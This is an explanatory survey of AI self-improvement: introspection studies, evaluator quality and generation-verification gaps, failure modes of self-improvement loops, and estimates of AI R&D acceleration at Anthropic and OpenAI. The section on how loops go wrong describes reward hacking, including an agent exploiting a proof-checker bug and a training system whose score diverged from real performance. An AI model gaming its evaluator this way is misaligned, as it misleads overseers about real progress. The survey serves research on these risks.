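Self-knowledge probably matters more for how long improvement takes than for whether it is possible. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas for changes to its harness, and each takes an hour to test. If it knows its own weaknesses well enough to pick the 10 most promising, it saves 990 hours. An agent that is wrong about its weaknesses may save as much time but miss the best idea.

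### The computability limit

Even a system that understood itself perfectly couldn't solve some problems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This limit also applies to programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose program P₀ writes P₁, which writes P₂, and so on up to Pₙ. One ordinary program could simulate the whole series, so a finite number of internal revisions can't enable a system to compute anything that ordinary programs cannot. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite Wiedermann's 2012 work for a limit of this kind.

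A related theorem by Henry Rice implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every rewrite of a program, whether it improves the program's behaviour. A system can still prove that some rewrites are improvements, or compare two versions on 10,000 test cases.

These limits still allow large practical gains. Switching from insertion sort to merge sort, for example, doesn't change what a program can compute in principle, but it makes the program much faster on long lists.

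There is also a limit on how much information a program can create by rewriting itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang mention a logarithmic bound from Mahoney's 2010 work. If a program rewrites itself a million times by fixed rules and without input, the last version can be specified by the first version and the number 1,000,000, and that number takes only 20 bits. In this sense the program has created almost no new information. But it can still become much more capable. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and already determine perfect play, yet a program that has played millions of games against itself is far stronger than one that has only the rules.

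Chen and colleagues list narrower limits that matter in practice: the need for grounding in outside evidence, the tendency of models to degrade when they train on their own output, and the supply of computing power.

### What models can report about their internal states

Current language models are far from able to describe themselves completely, but they may have some access to what is happening inside them. Anthropic tested this in experiments, first published in 2025, that altered a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a rough representation of the concept of dust. Lindsey then added this representation to the activations while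 the model answered a question about whether it detected an "injected thought".

A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported an injection before naming the concept. This order prevented the model from inferring the injection by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions. In one trial where the concept was "ocean", however, the model denied detecting anything but still mentioned the ocean.

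In another of Lindsey's experiments, which was closer to ordinary use, the researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. When they also added the concept of bread to the activations from before that answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model drew on its earlier internal state as well as the text.

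Training has a large effect on such reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections in one setting. After the researchers removed an internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. It both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials. The version before post-training reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. So post-training seems to create or bring out the ability to tell whether an injection occurred, and then partly suppress it.

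It's less clear what the models detect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were not altered. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well at separating injections from normal trials, often labelled these manipulated prompts as injections too. It performed near chance when the options were an altered prompt, altered activations and no change. It may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could produce the report "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity got too large, without representing the model's own state in any deeper sense.

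A simple alarm could still be useful for self-improvement if it were reliable. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight models with up to 15 billion weights and found that their answers did not distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones. Over more than 78,000 measurements, the models scored about 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their activations contained information that their answers did not reflect, since a simple classifier that read the activations directly was right 95.8% of the time for one model and 75.0% for another. A model trained specifically for the task did identify all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones.

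*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from models of similar size. The researchers altered the activations at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked the model to identify the place or say that nothing had changed. Average accuracy ranged from 44% for Llama 3.1 8B to 66% for Gemma 3 12B, against 10% for random guesses among the places. The researchers scored the first token of the answer, so the models could not have used their own writing as a clue.

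The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best, and kept the 300 concepts that models located most accurately in preliminary trials. Their figures show what models can do under favourable conditions, while Ferrara's are probably a better guide to what happens when nobody has looked for those conditions. Even then, performance in Zou and colleagues' study was fragile. When they shuffled the digits that labelled the places, Llama 3.1 8B correctly reported "none" in only 13% of unaltered trials.

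Other methods also give mixed results. Van Duijn and colleagues review an experiment in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to use information that its behaviour alone did not reveal. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models' accounts of their reasoning are also incomplete. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, the models used the hints but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

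The conjecture requires much more than all this. A system would have to simulate its own computation and predict the effect of a rewrite, not just report that the concept of dust is unusually active.

### What a model can learn about itself in a text-only session

A model in a text-only session can study its behaviour. It can solve ten multiplication problems, check them by another method, and find that it tends to drop a carried digit. It can also estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Larger models tend to be better at this, according to research reviewed by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang. Training or instructions may also supply facts about the model, such as that it is a language model. Lindsey notes that a model can state such a fact correctly without inspecting anything.

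An outside reader could also get much of this knowledge from the text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe experiments in which models estimated their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. The models estimated their own temperature no better than they estimated that of other models.

Self-testing within a single context has another weakness. If a model answers a question twice to see whether the result is stable, the first answer is in the context and may influence the second. A harness could put the question to 20 fresh copies and count how many give each answer, but a text-only session can't.

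The model can't read its weights in such a session, and it would gain little if someone pasted them in. Even a model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications to produce one token, and writing out that calculation would take far more than a million tokens. The model also can't change a weight and observe the effect, or confirm that its explanation of an answer describes the computation that produced it.

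A model's report that it often drops a carried digit might be correct even though its explanation of the cause is wrong. This may not matter much for improvement. An instruction to write out every carried digit could help even if that explanation is wrong, but someone has to compare the model's answers with the correct ones to find out whether it does.

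## How a system can tell that a change is an improvement

An evaluator is anything that scores a candidate answer or change, such as a person with the correct answers, a proof checker or the model's own opinion. A self-improvement loop proposes changes, scores them and keeps those that score well. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits to its harness, of which 10 would help and 90 would do harm. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time, on good and bad edits alike, will accept 9 of the good edits and 9 of the bad ones, so half the edits the agent keeps will make it worse. Editing faster wouldn't help, because good and bad edits would still accumulate at equal rates.

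Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the evaluator, which stands in for human judgement, limits what any such loop can achieve.

### Schaul's three conditions

In the extreme case, a loop receives nothing from outside. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines a closed system that contains a learning agent, and an observer outside it who judges how well the agent performs. The observer's judgement can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from an internal substitute, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul argues that the agent can still master any desired capability if three conditions hold:

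- **Feedback:** the substitute gives the agent enough information to learn from, and stays aligned with what the observer wants.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience is broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent has enough capacity, memory and computing power.

In Schaul's example, the agent writes mathematical proofs. A proof checker gives it a point for each new proof of a statement on a list, and the agent can build a second list of intermediate results. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem.

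Each condition can fail while the other two hold. If the checker has a bug that lets through proofs of false statements, the agent may earn points fastest by exploiting it. More learning would make this worse, because the agent would get better at earning points while the bug remained. If coverage fails, the agent may keep proving variations on easy results, which the checker scores correctly but which bring it no closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis. If scale fails, the agent makes progress but runs out of memory or time. Schaul largely sets this last problem aside because computing power may keep growing.

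The conditions are close to true by definition, because "broad enough" can only mean broad enough for the agent to succeed. They are more useful for diagnosing what a system lacks. In 2024, Schaul thought that no existing training method for language models gave a closed system adequate feedback. Predicting the next token, for example, gives no guidance beyond the training text, and human ratings have to come from outside the system.

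### The gap between generating and checking

A model that checks answers better than it writes them can improve its output by discarding what fails its own check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of this improvement the generation-verification gap, and define it as

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers and g is the model that checks them. J(f) is the expected quality of f's answers, û_g is the score g gives each answer, and w turns scores into weights, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The term f[w(û_g)] is the model f with its answers reweighted by w. With weights of 1 and 0, answers that fail never appear. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains by selecting among its own outputs.

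Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, and four are correct. An answer picked at random is correct with probability 0.40, which is J(f). The model then judges all ten, accepting three of the four correct answers and one of the six wrong ones, so its judgments are 80% accurate. An answer picked at random from the four it accepted is correct with probability 0.75. The gap is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35.

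The gap can differ even when the judge's accuracy is the same. If eight of the ten answers are correct and the judge accepts all ten, it is again 80% accurate, but the gap is zero. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares judges by the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct.

Solving a Sudoku takes a search, while checking a full grid only takes a look at each row, column and box, so one might expect checking to be easier than solving in general. Complexity theory has a general version of this idea, but it is less settled than papers on language models sometimes suggest. It is still unknown whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question. Lu and colleagues wrote that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time to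 solve. This was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held but unproven conjecture until OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Complexity theory describes how the difficulty of problems grows with their size, so we can learn little from it about whether a particular model is good at checking.

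### What the measurements show

Song and colleagues found that letting a model select among its own answers helped a lot on small Sudoku puzzles, but only for the largest models. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting by its own verdicts added 17 points. Versions with 7 billion weights or fewer gained almost nothing, so a task can be easy to check in principle and still too hard for a given model to check. On trivia questions the gain was below one point at every size. Song and colleagues suggest that checking adds little there because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't.

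Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, seem to contradict this. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. But this gap appeared when a model had had little exposure to a fact, and it usually closed with more training. They also supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues used answers the model generated. This difference matters because a model can't select a right answer it never produces, even if it would recognize it.

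Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models switched to the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A system that trains itself on new information could therefore still accept outdated answers when it checks its own work.

Models are also lenient towards their own work. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. Judges were more likely to accept a wrong answer the more it resembled what they would have written. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps partly because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and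 Qwen2.5. A small gain from self-checking can therefore mean that a model had already checked its work.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result on very difficult mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and the share they judged correctly was higher than the share they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models caught real errors.

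One might hope to close the remaining distance with more computing power. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two fairly small models produce 128 candidate solutions per problem and score them repeatedly. Even with the best method, the selected solution was correct 14.3 percentage points less often, on average, than at least one of the 128 was. If p is the probability that a model fails to rank a particular correct solution above a particular wrong one, then

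p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is squared bias and the second is variance, which measures how inconsistent the ranking is. Averaging many scores reduces the variance because random errors cancel out. But if the model usually scores the wrong solution higher, averaging makes it do so more consistently. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the error that remains as computing power grows.

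Larger models could also score higher with better selection among their attempts. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agent tasks, a perfect judge choosing among five attempts would add 13.0 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and 20.9 to Claude Fable 5.1's. These figures are upper limits and don't measure how well either model would choose.

Training can improve the evaluator. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that learned to find flaws by imitating the feedback it gave when it could see a reference solution. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. A generator and its evaluator could therefore improve together, although the first method still needs a source of reference solutions.

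### A ranking of evaluators

Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by tests and other results of running the work, then learned judges, and finally a model's unaided opinion. The more reliable evaluators cover fewer tasks.

A formal verifier, such as a proof checker, accepts a result only if every step follows from fixed rules. In self-play theorem proving, a system proposes its own conjectures and tries to prove them. It can continue indefinitely without accepting a false proof because the checker verifies each one. But the checker doesn't check whether the theorem is the right one to prove. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the original numbers, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets the specification.

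Tests are reliable but incomplete. They can pass a faulty program if they never trigger the fault, and they can reject a correct one. In SWE-bench, models try to fix real bugs, and each project's own tests determine whether the fix worked. According to *Veritas* (2026), 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks and flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject valid solutions. A later version, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 of the tasks that passed this screening.

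Learned judges are models trained or prompted to rate quality. They can assess an essay, which no test suite can. In a 2023 study that Chen and colleagues cite, language models agreed with people about 80% of the time. The models also had systematic biases, including a preference for longer answers and for answers they had written themselves.

Asking a model for its unaided opinion takes the fewest resources of any evaluation method, but is the most likely to approve a change that isn't an improvement. When Song and colleagues asked models to rate their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 more often than any other score. The ratings still carried some information, because selecting answers by them improved the mathematics results of medium-sized and large models.

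Chen and colleagues observe that self-improvement has worked best with more reliable evaluators, though they call this a pattern in the literature, not a measured law. Researchers also prefer tasks that are easy to check, which could explain part of the pattern.

### How loops go wrong

If an evaluator has a flaw, a loop can optimize the flaw instead of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without an obvious bug. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which optimizing against a learned judge raised true quality at first and then lowered it. They also describe A-Evolve-Training, a 2026 system that spent several weeks improving a language model with 30 billion weights, without human involvement. Partway through, its development score kept reaching new highs while its results on an external target stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to count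 suspiciously high development scores against a candidate.

A loop can also confirm its own errors. A model that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year may write a calendar program with that mistake and then approve the program. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models whose rewards depended on their own confidence. Training gave too much reward to confident mistakes, which reinforced them.

Loss of variety is slower and can look like progress. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models themselves had approved. Within two or three rounds, the gap had fallen almost to zero for models of every size. The models became more likely to find a correct answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one in many, because they had become more consistent and lost some of their rare correct answers. Repeated training on a model's own output can also degrade it more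 generally, which researchers call model collapse. Similarly, systems that invent their own practice problems tend to settle on the narrow range of problems that earns a reward.

Finally, a loop may keep optimizing a goal that is no longer worth pursuing. An agent might keep speeding up a sorting program after its users have switched to a database that returns everything already sorted. Its measurements would correctly show the program getting faster, but nobody would benefit.

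Chen and colleagues think a loop can detect self-confirmation and loss of variety from the inside, because it can observe that rewards follow confidence or that outputs are becoming more alike. They think it can't detect a stale goal this way, because it has only its own criteria to judge by. This seems right about variety and stale goals but too optimistic about self-confirmation, since rewards also follow confidence when a model is confident and correct. To find out which confident answers are wrong, the loop needs a check that doesn't share the model's mistakes. Detecting reward hacking also takes a separate check. A-Evolve-Training could detect that its score had become misleading only because it had a second score to compare it with.

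### The hard case of research judgement

A system that improves AI systems has to decide which experiments are worth running. No proof checker or test suite can determine this in advance, and running every experiment to find out may be very expensive.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can at least recognize a badly designed study. From 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, they selected 1,099 that reviewers had fairly consistently rated as high or low in soundness. A language model extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

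With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When a stricter prompt told them to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals but only 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every sound proposal. The average of their accuracy on sound proposals and their accuracy on unsound ones was about 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one, where random guessing would score 50%. The stricter prompt therefore made the models no better, on average, at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, although a few, including Claude Opus 4.6, did improve.

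The reviewers who supplied the labels had read the complete papers, so they may have marked a study down because of results that the models couldn't see. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models had received. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, however, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so the models seem to have difficulty mainly with subtler flaws. The study doesn't establish how well human experts could do on the task, and later models may do better than those tested.

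Anthropic argues that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Its evidence comes from sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%.

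Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show that the models had better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, since they faced the same 129 situations. It amounts to about 17 more wins, which is probably more than chance. However, a Claude model judged the suggestions and may favour those that resemble its own.

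SoundnessBench and Anthropic's test both concern decisions within a project whose goal someone has already chosen. Recognizing that the goal itself is outdated is a different skill. Chen and colleagues propose measuring it by giving systems deliberately outdated or badly specified objectives and scoring them on whether they detect the problem. As of July 2026, they knew of no benchmark that did this.

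## When improvements compound and when they fade

Even with a perfect evaluator, a self-improvement loop can slow down. Each improvement may help the system find the next one, but it also uses up an idea, and the easiest ideas tend to be used first. Cunningham and colleagues express the balance between these effects as a single number and estimate whether AI research has reached the point where progress would keep speeding up by itself.

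### Elasticity and the three regimes

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertilizer raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to fertilizer is 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues apply this to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same level of ability with less computing power. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, the factor by which better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model as good at predicting text as OpenAI's GPT-2. Let A be the level of efficiency, Ȧ the amount it rises each month, and g = Ȧ/A its growth rate. Let E be the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A. When A rises by 1%, Ȧ rises by about E percent, so the ratio g changes by about E − 1 percent. In logarithms,

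d log g / d log A = E − 1

The growth rate therefore rises with the level only if E is greater than 1. With outside inputs held fixed, this is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

Suppose efficiency starts out growing at 10% a month. If E is constant, the growth rate after one doubling is 10% × 2^(E−1), which gives three different futures:

| Elasticity E | Growth after one doubling | Growth after two doublings | Months taken by the first, second and third doublings |
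|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1% a month | 5.0% a month | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 |
| 1 | 10% a month | 10% a month | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 14.1% a month | 20% a month | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 |

All three rows describe a feedback loop that makes each version better than the last, which is all that Good's argument establishes. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with an elasticity below 1 as "fizzling out", though in this example the level never stops rising. It reaches four times its starting value after 20 months, compared with about 7.4 times if the elasticity is 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 20 months, when the formula gives an infinite level. No real system could reach that level, so the elasticity would have to fall before then.

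### The loop through AI capability

Each gain in algorithmic efficiency directly affects how hard the next one is to achieve. New ideas build on old ones, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find. In chip-making, this direct effect is too weak to produce self-sustaining acceleration, and studies have found the same for software and AI algorithms.

AI adds another path. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help to find better algorithms. To get the total, one multiplies the elasticities along each path and adds the results for all the paths:

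E = (efficiency → progress) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → progress)

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.4, 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises progress by 0.8%. The path through capability then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 0.8, so growth slows down. If models become more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability raises progress by 1.4%, the path contributes 0.7 and the total is 1.1, so growth accelerates.

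Revenue provides a longer path for improvements to compound. More capable models earn more, which pays for more computing power and data, which make the next models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues leave this path out of their main estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly, but it could raise a total from slightly below 1 to above 1.

### Bottlenecks

Elasticities can fall as a system improves. Suppose an experiment takes five days to code and another five to train a test model. An agent that writes code ten times faster cuts the total from ten days to 5.5. One that writes it instantly cuts the total to five, and further improvement in programming can't shorten the experiment any more.

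Human judgement may be a bottleneck of this kind. Anthropic argues that AI progress would show compounding acceleration even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People would set the direction, a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. This supports a large speedup, but the speedup would stop growing unless AI also made setting the direction faster. If setting the direction is 5% of the work and never gets faster, research can become at most 20 times faster, even if Claude does everything else instantly.

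The role of computing power for experiments is harder to assess. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If AI supplied the work of a million researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, how much progress sped up would depend on how well research effort can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, extra effort can make up for scarce computing power indefinitely, but if it is below 1, progress eventually reaches a ceiling no matter how much effort is available.

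Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their baseline model gives an estimate well above 1, but a second model that accounts for the size of the most advanced AI models gives one below 1.

The two models measure computing power differently. Suppose a company has 100 times as much computing power for research as it had five years ago, but its largest AI model also takes 100 times as much to train. In the baseline model, the input has grown 100-fold. In the other model, the input is the number of experiments the company could run at close to full size, which hasn't changed. Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn about large AI models from small ones. If small experiments are a good guide, a company can run many of them and choose them carefully.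 If important effects appear only at full size, researchers with better ideas still need more chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, although this would be expensive.

Progress could also stall if final training runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining was 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. Many improvements may therefore give their full benefit only in larger runs. But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected computing power to keep increasing. If computing power were fixed, they or their AI systems might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

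Data could also limit progress. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering poor text out of pretraining data probably helps only once, but AI systems might help create new material for later stages of training, such as automatically scored practice tasks.

AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, for example, even a perfect programmer can only double that. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per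 run, while spending on human researchers kept producing results for longer. The test covers only one task, and the agents' curve came from a single run, but it shows how a loop can look strong at first and soon fade.

### The 15% threshold

To estimate whether AI research already meets the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human work, AI work and experiments into one quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three numbers:

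(return to research effort) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The return to research effort is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, measures capability. The third number is how much the index rises when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, which is about 6.5 points.

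There is almost no direct evidence about the middle number, so they calculated how large it would have to be. They got 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

One can check this another way. Each further tripling of efficiency has required research effort to triple as well. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, and if each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points multiply it by almost three. Better models would therefore supply all the growth in effort that the next tripling requires, without the company hiring anyone or buying more chips.

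For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return over that period was probably even lower.

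This suggests that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all of training. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort only tripled, the threshold would be about 7%, below the 9% return. The 9% is also an average, so the current return could be well above 15% if most of the productivity gain came with the last few points. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

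### Evidence from Anthropic

Claude's share of new code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Some of the additional code also comes from work that would not have happened without AI, such as long-postponed repairs.

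The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll in which 130 research staff compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced on the same kinds of projects without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that the figure is literally true, meaning that AI helps as much as if every technical employee did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking.

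METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. However, METR researcher Thomas Kwa also argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than double what each researcher can do.

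None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves are improving. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its tests were getting too easy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below twice as fast, and that METR calculated a speed of 1.97 times from one of the report's leading indicators.

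Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then made its own estimate. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

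Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions, such as how task difficulty varies, give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

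The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations: the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier models were better than their scores suggested, part of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the computing power used for training did not start to grow faster, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of this.

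Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge that finding.

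Something other than coding agents may explain Anthropic's faster progress. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that progress at OpenAI also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, although coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began to benefit later from the same advance in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, likewise found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

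If a new training method caused the change, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new, faster rate. If AI assistance caused it and the elasticity is above 1, progress should get faster with each generation. So far the data show one change of rate, which fits both explanations. According to Brinsa, the unreleased models that METR included make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but a lasting change to a constant new rate would not be self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic's staff and computing power also kept growing during the period, whereas the condition concerns what would happen if they stopped growing.

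### Evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues take the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. But it does not show how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result, and part of any gain comes from giving the agents more computing power, not from more capable models.

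The increase could also raise the 15% threshold. If research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year and algorithmic efficiency does not, the return to research effort is below 1, and each ECI point would have to add more than 15%. Cunningham and colleagues leave the increase out of their calculation because AI work is probably still a small share of research spending.

### Forecasts and what they assume

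Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that METR's estimate implies a far larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computing power. If each contributed half of it before, and computing power grows no faster now, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
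2. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of the speedup, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may need to be about ten.

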